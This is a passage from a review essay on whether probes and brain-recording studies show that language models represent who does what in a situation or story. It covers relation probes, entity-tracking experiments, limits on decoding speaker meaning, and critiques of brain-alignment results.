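Take the description "The cup is to the right of the ball. The shirt is above the ball." Suppose B maps the ball's hidden state to (0, 0), the cup's to (1, 0) and the shirt's to (0, 1). The direction for "right of" is (1, 0) and the direction for "above" is (0, 1).

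| Pair | δ | Distance | Match with "right of" | Match with "above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and ball | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shirt and ball | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shirt and cup | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The shirt and the cup are further apart than the other pairs, which is correct because the text doesn't relate them directly. If you subtract the cup from the ball instead, δ becomes (−1, 0) and the match with "right of" becomes −1, so "left of" is the same relation in the opposite direction.

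Training adjusts B and the directions together. One part of the training goal rewards distances in the right order, where the true distance between two things is the number of relations on the shortest path between them. The other part pushes the match towards 1 for a relation that holds, −1 for its reverse and 0 for other relations.

Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote programs to generate descriptions in five domains: the order of variables ("x is greater than z"), objects on a grid, people who follow or help one another, family trees, and metro maps. They shuffled the sentences and varied which of two things came first, for instance by switching between "follows" and "is followed by". Because related things tend to be mentioned close together, they also ended each text with a list of all the names in a fixed order, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and read the hidden states there.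 Since the list comes last, a causal model's states at that point can also reflect the whole description.

The examples in which people follow or help one another directly test whether a probe can decode who does what to whom. Because the word order varies, a probe can't do well just by detecting who comes first.

Each probe was trained on 30 structures, each described in 20 ways, and tested on 50 new structures. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were highest around layers 12 to 15. Spearman's ρ between true and predicted distances reached about 0.80, and for the type of relation it reached 0.50 to 0.70, depending on the domain. Both correlations were near zero on the same network with random weights. A correlation of 0.80 doesn't mean that the probe found 80% of the relations.

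Some of the differences between domains have simple explanations. The probe could already read family relations fairly well in the early layers, probably because names such as James and Amelia indicate gender. Family trees also can't fit the scheme exactly. If "mother" and "father" are fixed directions, going from a child to the mother and then to her father leads to the same point as going to the father and then to his mother. The probe therefore puts the maternal grandfather and the paternal grandmother in the same place, though it can still be right about close relatives.

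Two results limit what the probe shows about larger situations. Scores fell as descriptions included more things, and adding just two cut the score for the type of relation in metro maps and social interactions by more than half. Scores also dropped substantially when the names were new to the probe, although they stayed well above the random baseline. New wording for the relations, such as "assists" instead of "helps", lowered scores less. The probe has evidently learned something general about relations, but part of its success depends on a list of 13 names.

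The researchers then asked Llama questions such as which variable comes immediately above y. Larger errors in the type of relation were correlated with lower scores for the right answer, but larger errors in distance weren't. Adding a relation's direction to the hidden state of the correct answer raised the probability of that answer in the middle layers, and subtracting it lowered the probability, so the direction affects the output. But the experiment measured only the probability of the right answer, and didn't test whether swapping the pilot and the teacher would make the model reverse its answer about who follows whom.

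### Keeping up with a story

The Polar Probe's descriptions are static, but the facts in a story change. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to recover the facts after every sentence of stories from bAbI. These are artificial texts about people who walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up a football and goes to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although this isn't written in the text.

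A linear probe on a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B gave the right location for an object only 42.0% of the time, and it never got a whole story right. Liu then broke the problem into parts. One decoder predicted where each person was and another predicted who held each object. Both could learn how an event changes the previous state. A fixed rule did the rest:

object's location now = its holder's location, if someone holds it

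object's location now = its previous location, if nobody holds it

Accuracy rose to 98.1%, with 82.8% of stories correct from beginning to end.

Liu's control experiment shows that we can't conclude from this result that Qwen keeps an almost perfect record of the story. The decoder scored 98.5% when it received only the input embeddings of the words in the current sentence, which contain nothing about earlier sentences. It only needs to recognise that Mary has gone to the garden, and it can store that information itself. This is the old problem of a probe learning the task, here extended to a whole story. The 42.0% score is more informative about Qwen, but it could mean either that Qwen has no running record of where objects are or that a linear probe can't read the record.

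Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested more directly for a running record. They used a version of a task that Kim and Schuster designed to avoid the easy cases in Alchemy. A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then a series of changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to complete the sentence.

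At that last "the", the researchers trained two sets of linear probes on CodeLlama-13B. One set predicted which box each object was in. Its accuracy stayed below 30% for objects mentioned in the text, where guessing gives about 12%. The other set predicted only whether each object was in the box in question, and reached nearly 90%, where guessing gives 50%. The 90% is partly due to the many objects that were not in that box. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually there. They did much worse at earlier points in the text, with corresponding figures of 29% and 13% just after each change.

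Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts when the question makes clear which box matters, rather than updating a picture of the world as it reads. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. These real models are therefore more like the imagined model that answers questions about a story by going back to the words than the one that builds up a record, although, unlike either of them, they make mistakes.

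Their analysis of removals explains some of those mistakes. When a text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the models mark the jar as removed without linking that mark to Box 2. This works as long as there is only one jar. But when the hat was in Box 3 and the text said to remove it from Box 0, CodeLlama wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of cases, and Llama did so in 49%. Erasing the mark from the hidden state at the word "hat" made the models include the hat again in 66% and 59% of those failures, respectively.

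A probe on the hidden state at the box number could also predict whether an object had been removed, and it was more accurate than a probe on the hidden state at the object. Yet erasing the removal information at the box number didn't bring back the removed object. Someone who relied on probe accuracy would have picked the wrong place as the one where the model uses this information, and credited the model with tracking which box the object had left.

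These findings are compatible with the earlier probing results. BART and T5 process text in both directions, so their hidden states for a beaker at the start of a text can reflect what happens to it later, which is impossible in a causal model such as CodeLlama. The Polar Probe reads hidden states from a list of all the names at the end, and that list may itself cause the model to combine the facts about each one. But Tang and colleagues' results do undermine the idea that if a situation can be decoded, the model must have been tracking it all along.

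CodeLlama is also poor at this task. After one change to a box, it gave the exact contents only 12.6% of the time, even when empty boxes were excluded. Both models are now old, and one that does the task better might keep a fuller record.

### Stories closer to natural ones

Lists of boxes are very different from ordinary stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote templates for short narratives about someone tidying a room. In one, Dora puts a book into a basket and stops to check her phone. Harder versions have more objects, places and moves. The study tested only outputs, so it can't show what any hidden state contains, but it does show how well people do the task.

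The researchers recruited 48 people and excluded those who scored below 50% on a task. When the rest wrote down where an object ended up, they were right 87.2% of the time on the simplest stories and 65.0% on the hardest ones they read. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were right almost every time at every level. Replacing the objects with made-up words such as "bood", or with unlikely things such as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points, so they weren't relying on where books and keys usually go.

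People had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. A language model can use attention to go back to any word, so the comparison partly measures human memory. Kim and Schuster suggest letting people reread the text, which would make the comparison fairer.

Drożdż and Heilbron also report human-level tracking in a model with only 410 million parameters, but on an easier test that compares the probabilities of two continuations. Some of their examples can be solved with a shortcut. In one, Dora puts a photo into a bag. The right continuation has her take it out of the bag, and the wrong one has her take it out of a drawer that the story never mentioned. A model could get this right just by giving higher probability to places already mentioned. The made-up words don't prevent this, because they replace only the objects.

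In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied stories instead of a simulated world. They asked four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story", and collected 500 stories from each. GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, then picked out 23,355 main events and marked whether each one changed something within a character, between characters, or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label. Three people checked 30 of the stories, and at least two of them accepted 91.9% of the events. For events that all three accepted, their agreement with the labels ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

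At the end of each event, Jung and colleagues used linear probes to predict the labels of events that the model had yet to write. The probes did better than chance for at least four events ahead. The text so far might be enough to make these predictions, so they also trained the same kind of predictor on a separate model's embeddings of that text. The probes beat both main versions of this predictor only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Their success further ahead could therefore come from information in the text already written.

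The next-event direction for changes between characters also had some effect on the writing of one model, OLMo. Pushing its hidden states along this direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it by 24. The same method failed with Gemma, even though the probes predicted such events well in both models. Strong pushes in either direction reduced the share and often made Gemma's text incoherent.

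### What still has no label

The studies differ a good deal in how much of a story their labels could ever describe.

| Study | What the texts can be about | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Seven beakers, or a game with a fixed layout of rooms | Records of the simulated world |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | 13 names per domain, plus 13 for testing, and at most six relations | The program that generates the structures |
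| Liu | Four people, three objects and six rooms | A simulator |
| Tang and colleagues | 100 objects, seven boxes and three kinds of change | The program that generates the changes |
| Drożdż and Heilbron | Six names, 12 ordinary objects and four places | Story templates |
| Jung and colleagues | Anything the models chose to write | GPT-6 Sol, with a sample checked by people |

All but the last are small, closed worlds. The last is less restricted, but its labels are very coarse and record only that something changed within a character, not what changed.

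This is still enough to refute the strongest version of the 2019 objection. Who follows whom, where things are and the consequences of an unmentioned change are all above the word level, and researchers can label them with little effort or dispute. But Toneva and Wehbe said only that high-level meaning was difficult to capture, and for a real novel it still is. Of the five dimensions along which readers connect events, these worlds cover space and the people and objects involved. Time is little more than the order of the sentences, cause is a handful of fixed rules, and the characters have no goals.

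A program could add some of what is missing by giving a character a motive that determines what the character does. Yu and colleagues' probes for intention, which also used constructed stories, are a step in this direction. Jung and colleagues' label for changes within a character covers new motives as well as thoughts and feelings, so a probe for it wouldn't distinguish a wish for revenge from a moment of grief.

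Point of view depends partly on who knows what, and a simulator could record which events each character has seen. If Anna takes the key out of the drawer while Tom is out, the simulator can label Tom as still expecting to find it there. A narrator who lies or leaves things out is harder to label, because the label depends on how the narrator tells the story as well as on what happened.

Training a probe to detect irony requires carefully paired examples. "What a lovely day" is probably sincere in sunshine and ironic in a storm, but a probe trained on those two cases could simply detect the storm. The data would also need an example in which someone says it sincerely in the same storm, such as a farmer who has waited months for rain.

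None of the six studies in the table labels irony, narrative point of view or theme, and theme is the least suited to this approach. A simulator can record that Anna lost her keys and slept at her sister's, but no fact in the simulated world determines whether the story is about carelessness or about having someone to turn to. The labels would have to come from readers. Where readers disagree, a probe could learn to predict the majority's answer, or how divided they are, even if there is no correct answer.

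## How much of a speaker's meaning can be recovered from text alone?

If someone says "What a lovely day" during a storm and the transcript doesn't mention the storm, a probe for irony will fail even if the network has processed the words perfectly. Researchers need to know whether the text contained the speaker's meaning before they attribute the failure to the network or the probe.

### The octopus and the coconut

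Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to communicate, and text contains only the words. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus listens in on two people's messages through an undersea cable. It may learn to use "coconut" correctly, but the messages wouldn't help it pick out a coconut from other objects.

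They argued similarly that source code alone doesn't show what a program does when it runs. One reply is that real code often includes tests, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which show what some of it does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a perfect learner could learn from such tests. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. But they also constructed languages in which an expression's value depends on the surrounding text, and for these no finite number of tests is enough.

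Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on programs that move a robot around a grid. A probe could read the robot's intermediate positions from the model's hidden states, though the training text never gave them, and the probe's accuracy increased as training went on. But each program came with examples of its inputs and outputs, so the result doesn't refute the claim that a model can't learn what programs mean from code alone.

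Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning does not depend on contact with objects. "Justice", for example, has no object to point at. Even "postage stamp" seems to get its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts: you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. It would still be a stamp if it were made of glass or existed only online. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to infer the relations between those concepts from text, much as astronomers can infer gravity from the moon's movements.

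This is a good reply to the claim that text contains no meaning, and it gives a reason for probing. If meaning consists in how internal states relate to each other, you have to examine a network's states to settle what it means, because its training data can't settle that. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, what one looks like, but they don't think that part is the whole meaning.

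In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a language model's lack of contact with the world isn't a good reason to deny that its words refer. Suppose all Luke has heard about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is one false sentence, which credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so he refers to Peano without knowing anything substantial and true about him. The history of the name's use connects it to Peano, and a language model's training text has the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer.

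Even if a network's words refer to things in the world because of where its training text came from, a probe couldn't find this kind of reference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. Two identical networks, trained in the same way on identical text from the two planets, would have identical hidden states, yet "water" would refer to a different liquid in each.

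Critics have raised several objections to this reply. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't generally determine what it refers to. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker who knows nothing about a thing may still have to intend to refer to it in order to do so. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept a version of the argument for names and words such as "water", but point out that it doesn't work for "here", "now" or "them", because you can't work out who someone means by "them" today from the word's history.

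*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. For a probe that has to recover what one speaker meant on one occasion, though, the problem with "them" or the builder's "Slab!" matters more than the coconut example.

### The uncertainty an utterance leaves

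Cheng and Cotterell calculate how much this problem limits a probe. They write M for the meaning the speaker intends, U for the utterance (the words the speaker produces) and C for the context, which is everything else, including the earlier conversation. Z is a representation of the utterance, such as a network's hidden states. A function g computes Z from U, and a decoder f, such as a probe, predicts M from Z.

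The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after the utterance has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is what remains even for a listener who knows the whole context. The second is what the context would resolve.

Suppose a book club has five members, all women, and you see a message that reads "She gave it back". If "she" is equally likely to be any of the five, the uncertainty is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and no decoder can be right more than 20% of the time. Now suppose the message answered the question "Has Anna still got your ladder?" The question singles out Anna, so the uncertainty given the context, H(M | U, C), is 0, and all 2.32 bits come from missing context. If the question had been about Anna and her sister, two equally likely candidates would remain. One bit of uncertainty would then persist even for a reader who knew the context, and the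 missing context would account for the other 1.32.

Theorem 1 turns the uncertainty into a ceiling on accuracy. If p is the probability that the decoder is right and n is the number of possible meanings, then

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(n − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). In words, the more uncertainty the utterance leaves about the meaning, the less often any decoder can be right, whatever representation it reads.

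The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result. Someone who has the decoder's guess and wants to know the true meaning must first find out whether the guess is right, which takes at most H₂(p) bits on average. If it's wrong, they must also find out which of the other n − 1 meanings is the true one, which takes at most log₂(n − 1) bits. These amounts have to cover all the uncertainty that Z leaves, which is at least as much as U leaves, because hidden states add no information to the input.

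Since p appears on both sides, you have to solve for it numerically or check a value. In the book club, n is 5 and H₂(0.2) is 0.72, so the right-hand side is 1 − (2.32 − 0.72) / 2 = 0.2, which is exactly the true limit. But the ceiling can be far too high. If there were 12 possible meanings and each utterance left five of them equally likely, a decoder couldn't do better than 20%, but the formula would give a ceiling of about 61%.

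The theorem applies to any decoder of any representation, including a person who sees only the message. That person may know what every word means and still be unable to tell who gave the ladder back, so the result is narrower than the paper's title, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, suggests.

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorem on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and 15 symbols. Ten symbols each had one fixed meaning, while the other five could have any of the ten meanings, depending on the context. Cheng and Cotterell varied how often each kind of symbol appeared and trained small networks to guess the meaning without the context. Accuracy rose as the symbols became more informative and always stayed below the ceiling.

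### Dropped pronouns

Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun if the listener can work it out. For example, someone who asks a friend "Have chewing gum?" after dinner means "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell used 904,996 short television subtitles, each with one of 12 possible pronouns. The speaker had dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of them. The researchers ran a sample of 50,000 subtitles, one at a time, through six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and trained decoders to predict the pronoun from the last token's hidden state.

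A simple baseline copies the pronoun if the subtitle contains one and otherwise guesses "I". It is right 85% of the time, so "I" is correct for roughly a quarter of the dropped pronouns. The theoretical ceiling is 93% or 94% (the paper gives both figures). No model exceeded it, and none did much better than the baseline, even with the best layer and settings. Three of the models had also been trained on images, but that didn't help, presumably because none of them was given the scene.

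The 94% ceiling is a poor guide to how much a decoder can recover. Cheng and Cotterell seem to have calculated it from only 13 possible utterances, one for each pronoun and one for a dropped pronoun. If a decoder is given only one of these 13 utterances, the baseline is already the best possible strategy, so the true limit is 85%. But the models read whole sentences, and the other words can provide clues. For example, a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than "I". The true limit for whole sentences is unknown and could be above 94%. The models' small gain from the rest of the sentence is more informative than the ceiling, because it suggests that the rest of the sentence contains few clues or that these models and decoders missed them.

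### Colours

The second experiment uses a game from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017). Two players see the same three colour chips, and one describes a chip for the other to pick. Listeners chose correctly 97% of the time when the colours were all far apart, 90% when one of the other chips was close to the target, and 83% when all three were close together. Speakers may describe the same chip differently depending on the other two, and a reader can't interpret "darker" without knowing what the chip is being compared with.

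Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They trained decoders to predict the target's position in a three-dimensional colour space, where each dimension runs from 0 to 1, from the description alone. They estimated that the highest possible accuracy was 70% when a guess within 0.2 of the target counts as correct, and all six models scored below that.

There are infinitely many colours, so this ceiling needs a second theorem. Cheng and Cotterell choose reference colours at least twice the allowed error apart, assign every colour to the nearest one, and apply the first theorem to the reference colours. They wrongly assume that a guess within the allowed error always has the same nearest reference colour as the target. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the allowed error is 0.25, and the reference points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose also that "darkish" means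 either 0.24 or 0.26, with equal probability. A decoder that guesses 0.25 is always close enough, but the nearest reference point is 0 for 0.24 and 0.5 for 0.26. The theorem would therefore give a ceiling of about 77% for a decoder that is right every time.

So the 70% is a rough guide, not a proven limit. It also depends on how well a trained classifier could predict the reference colours, so a better classifier might have raised it. None of this affects the first theorem, which doesn't use reference points.

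### When the context is in the text

A language model usually gets more than one utterance. If you write T for the earlier text and R for the rest of the context, you can divide the uncertainty again:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, T, R) + I(M; T | U) + I(M; R | U, T)

A model that reads the earlier text could resolve the middle part. In the book club, the question about Anna's ladder was also a message, so a model that received both messages would have everything it needed. The last part includes things like the weather and the chips on the screen, which also become text if someone describes them.

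However, a model may not use the context it has. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, Li, Chen and He (2026) tested seven models on dropped pronouns, with the surrounding text supplied. When asked what a dropped pronoun referred to, the models were right only about 20% to 30% of the time. The researchers also had them translate passages into English, which usually requires supplying the missing pronouns, and two bilingual annotators judged the results for 269 dropped pronouns. The table shows the percentage that four of the models translated correctly when given the plain text, when warned that pronouns were missing, and when the position of each missing pronoun was marked.

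| Model | Plain text | With a warning | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 34.2 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.6 | 47.2 | 65.4 |
| o4-mini | 38.1 | 50.4 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.6 | 54.9 | 79.0 |

The warning contained no information about who did what in the passage, but DeepSeek-R1's score still rose by 19 points. Most of what the model needed must have been in the text or in what it had learned in training. Li and colleagues left out the most expensive models of the time, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now. They do show that a model can miss meaning even when the text provides more than enough information to recover it.

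### Reading a failed probe

Researchers should compare a probe's score with the best score possible from the text alone. In the book club, the best a probe can do is pick the right woman 20% of the time. If it scored 60% on new messages, the researchers should look for a clue they had overlooked, such as a writing style that reveals who is talking about whom.

Nobody can calculate the best possible score exactly for natural text. A practical substitute is to show people only the words the network had received at that point and ask them what the speaker meant. If they can't tell either, the probe's failure is no evidence against the network. If they agree on the right answer, the words contained enough information for a reader with ordinary knowledge, so the problem is in the network, the probe or the choice of hidden state.

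Researchers can also add the missing context as text and retrain the probe. For the colour game, they could describe the other two chips before the speaker's message. If the score rises, missing context was at least part of the problem. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the description, just as DeepSeek-R1 seems not to have used much of its context until it got the warning.

Cheng and Cotterell treat decodability as necessary but not sufficient for representing a speaker's meaning, and they didn't test whether the models use the information the decoders found.

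Missing context explains a probe's failure better for some texts than for others. People in a television scene can see each other, so their words leave out a great deal. A novelist has to put most of the context on the page because the reader can't see the scene. If a probe can't find who betrayed whom in a hidden state computed from the whole novel, missing context is unlikely to be the reason. But with a window of ten words, like some of those Toneva and Wehbe used, the network doesn't receive most of that context.

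## Do brain recordings capture meaning that tasks miss?

Someone reading a chapter in a brain scanner has context that a ten-word window leaves out. Halfway through, they know who is angry with whom and why, and this may affect the recorded brain activity. If it does, a network that tracks the same things should predict the recordings better than one that doesn't.

The 2019 encoding models couldn't test this well. A network's hidden state contains a lot of information about the last few words, and a reader's brain activity also depends on those words, so an encoding model might predict that activity accurately from word-level information alone.

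### Subtracting the words

Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, removed information about individual words before predicting brain activity. They were looking for what they call supra-word meaning, such as the eating implied by "Mary finished the apple", or the difference between John giving Mary an apple and Mary giving John one.

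They ran a text through the half of ELMo that reads from left to right and took the hidden state c after each word. They then trained a function f to predict c from x, the embeddings of the individual words nearby, and kept only the part it couldn't predict:

r = c − f(x)

Suppose one of the numbers in c is 0.9 after "finished the apple", and f predicts 0.4 from the separate words. The remaining 0.5 might reflect that the apple was eaten, or any other information ELMo computed by combining the words.

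Nine people read a book chapter in an fMRI scanner, and eight read it during MEG. Encoding models that used the full hidden state predicted fMRI activity in all eight regions tested. Models that used only the remainder r predicted it reliably in just two, the front and back of the temporal lobes. The researchers found the same temporal result when they replaced ELMo with GPT-2, and again in six other people who watched a film. An encoding model fitted to part of the left posterior temporal lobe in one person also predicted activity at the front of the temporal lobe in others, so the two areas seem to process some of the same information.

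This is decent evidence that ELMo and the temporal lobes have something in common beyond single words. But it fits badly with Toneva and Wehbe's 2019 classification of the temporal lobe as a word-level area and the angular gyrus as a passage-only area, because the remainder predicted activity in the temporal lobe but not in the angular gyrus. The failure in the angular gyrus could be due to a lack of data, as Toneva and colleagues say of a frontal region. But if the temporal lobe handles both words and their combinations, a match there doesn't show which of the two a layer contains.

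The experiment also doesn't show what r contains. It might include who gave the apple to whom, but also the sentence's grammar, the reader's position in the sentence, or the topic of the previous paragraph.

The remainder didn't predict MEG recordings at any time or in any part of the head, although the full hidden state predicted them well. The result was the same with GPT-2 and for one person who listened to 70 minutes of stories. Toneva and colleagues suggest that the brain may maintain combined meaning through neurons that don't fire in sync. These neurons would use oxygen, so their activity would show up in fMRI, but they would hardly change the magnetic field that MEG measures. The researchers consider it less likely that the activity is too spread out for MEG, since the remainder predicted 5% to 10% of cortical voxels in fMRI, mostly in the temporal lobes. If they are right, MEG, one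 of the two kinds of recording used in 2019, may detect little of the meaning that the recordings were supposed to reveal.

### Cancelling out next-word prediction

Hidden states might also match the brain because both reflect which word is likely to come next. Merlin and Toneva (2022) tried to rule this out in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, using three small versions of GPT-2 and the fMRI recordings of eight people reading the Harry Potter chapter.

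They scrambled the 20 words in each input, which keeps the words but can turn "Harry throws the broom" into "The broom throws Harry". They also trained copies of the models on other parts of the chapter. They chose the point in this training at which scrambling harmed the copies' next-word predictions about as much as it harmed the originals'. Then they compared how much brain alignment each had lost:

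what remains = (trained copy − trained copy, scrambled) − (original − original, scrambled)

Suppose scrambling the input lowers the copy's correlation with brain activity from 0.13 to 0.08, and the original's from 0.10 to 0.07. The copy's drop is larger by 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. The effects of single words and of next-word prediction should cancel in this subtraction, so the 0.02 should come from something else, such as how the words combine.

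Something remained, mainly in the lower frontal lobe and the angular gyrus. Toneva and colleagues' remainder had not predicted a reliable share of the activity in either region. Both methods therefore give evidence of something beyond single words, but their results differ on where it is.

The cancellation also assumes that brain alignment rises in a straight line as next-word prediction improves. In Merlin and Toneva's data, the correlation between the two was 0.61, so next-word prediction accounted for about 37% of the variation in alignment. With such a loose relationship, equal losses in prediction needn't produce equal losses in alignment. The remaining effect also shrank as the models got larger, which Merlin and Toneva attribute to the small amount of training text. They say the effect is probably due to information about several words at once. That could include grammar, so the effect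 may have nothing to do with the situation the sentence describes.

### Training models on whole books

A story unfolds over hundreds of words. In *Training Language Models to Summarize Narratives Improves Brain Alignment*, Aw and Toneva (2022) took four models that can read long texts and compared them with copies trained to summarise books. Each training example paired a chapter, averaging more than 5,000 words, with a human-written summary of about 500 words. None of the books was a Harry Potter novel.

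After this training, all four models predicted the brain activity of the eight Harry Potter readers better. They improved only when they received between 20 and 1,000 words of the chapter at a time, not five or fewer, as you'd expect if the training had helped them use context. Alignment was highest at around 500 words, whereas Aw and Toneva put the peak for the 2019 networks at about 50.

The improvement in brain alignment probably wasn't due to better word prediction, because only one of the four models got better at predicting missing words in the chapter, and two got worse. Not every kind of summary training helped, because a model trained to summarise news articles aligned with the brain hardly better than before.

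To find out what had improved, Aw and Toneva looked separately at the moments in the chapter that involved characters, emotions and movements. Alignment improved for all three, but most for characters. Aw and Toneva take this as a sign that the models had developed a deeper understanding of the story.

A simpler explanation is that summaries are full of names. One of the training examples, a summary of a chapter of *Sense and Sensibility*, names six people in one paragraph. A model that learns to write such summaries needs to keep names prominent in its hidden states. This could improve the match with brain recordings whenever a name appears, even if the model has learned nothing new about what the characters do. A better test would use passages with the same names in different roles.

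Aw and Toneva also needed labels marking where the characters, emotions and movements were in the text, because the brain recordings showed that something had improved but not what it was.

### How a shuffled split leaks the answer

An encoding model's score depends a lot on which part of the recording researchers hold back for the test. In a much-cited 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of recordings. In one set, GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, explained all the variation that wasn't due to noise. They concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, but they had assigned individual samples to the training and test sets at random.

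*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the same recordings. The problem is that brain activity at one moment resembles the activity a few seconds earlier, partly for reasons unrelated to the text.

A voxel's activity might be 5.0, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.1 during the four sentences of a passage about dogs, and close to 3 throughout a passage about ships. If the third sentence about dogs is in the test set and the other three are in the training set, a regression can predict the voxel's activity for that sentence almost perfectly from features that identify the passage, even if those features carry no information about dogs. If the researchers hold out the whole passage, the regression can't do this because the training set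 contains no sentences from it.

To measure the size of the leak, the researchers built a model that represents only which samples are close together in time. Each sentence gets a list of numbers, and sentences from different passages never share a non-zero position. For two passages of four sentences, the first two lists might be

sentence 1: (1, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

sentence 2: (0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

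and the second passage would use only the last four positions. The lists contain no information about the words.

With randomly shuffled samples, this model did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three sets of recordings. According to Hadidi and colleagues, it accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained when people read short passages, more than 50% when patients with electrodes on the brain read separate sentences, and nearly all of it when people listened to stories. When the researchers instead held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, its score necessarily fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero.

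The leak also changed which layers appeared to predict the brain best. On the passages, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL did best with shuffled samples, while the middle layers did best when whole passages were held back. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the words of a sentence. The leak is therefore unlikely to explain Toneva and Wehbe's middle-layer result from 2019, because they held back a whole quarter of the chapter at a time.

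Some of the 2021 conclusions did not hold. Models that read only from left to right no longer predicted the brain recordings consistently better than models that read in both directions. But models that use context still beat fixed word embeddings on all three sets of recordings.

### Length, position and single words

Even with a proper split, a network may predict the brain for uninteresting reasons. Feghhi and colleagues tested how much of GPT2-XL's success on the passages they could reproduce with simple features. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in brain activity that a model explains, and calculated

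share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple features) / R² of GPT2-XL

If the simple features explain 3.0% of the variation, GPT2-XL also explains 3.0%, and the two together explain 3.6%, then GPT2-XL adds only 0.6 points to what the simple features explain. The simple features account for the other 2.4 points, or 80% of the variation GPT2-XL explains.

The passages came from two experiments, one with nine readers and the other with six. Each row of the table adds a feature to those above it, and the figures are the percentage of GPT2-XL's success that the features so far account for.

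| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| Fixed word embeddings | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Which sense of each word applies | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| Grammatical structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

For the word embeddings in the second row, Feghhi and colleagues first replaced each pronoun with what it referred to, which added a little context. Simpler embeddings without this step did about as well (85.4% and 90.1%), so a model that ignores all context can reproduce more than four fifths of GPT2-XL's success at predicting these readers' brain recordings.

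In earlier work, an untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, predicted brain activity surprisingly well, and some researchers took this to mean that the transformer's design is brain-like. Sentence length and position accounted for practically all of the untrained network's success. In the electrode recordings, the position of each word in its sentence accounted for 81.6% of the trained network's success at predicting brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues report that word rate, the number of words in a given stretch of time, is also competitive with trained networks.

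These percentages may somewhat understate the role of high-level meaning. When two explanations overlap, the calculation attributes the overlap to the simpler one. A funeral scene contains words such as "coffin" and "grief", so word embeddings will account for much of the brain activity that comes from following the scene, even if readers would react differently to the same words in a joke. The passages were also only three or four sentences long, which leaves little room for a story.

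The numbers behind the table are small. GPT2-XL explained 3.2% of the variation in one experiment and 3.7% in the other. Much of the unexplained variation is noise, but the explained part is still a small signal in which to look for plot or motive.

### How far the criticism reaches

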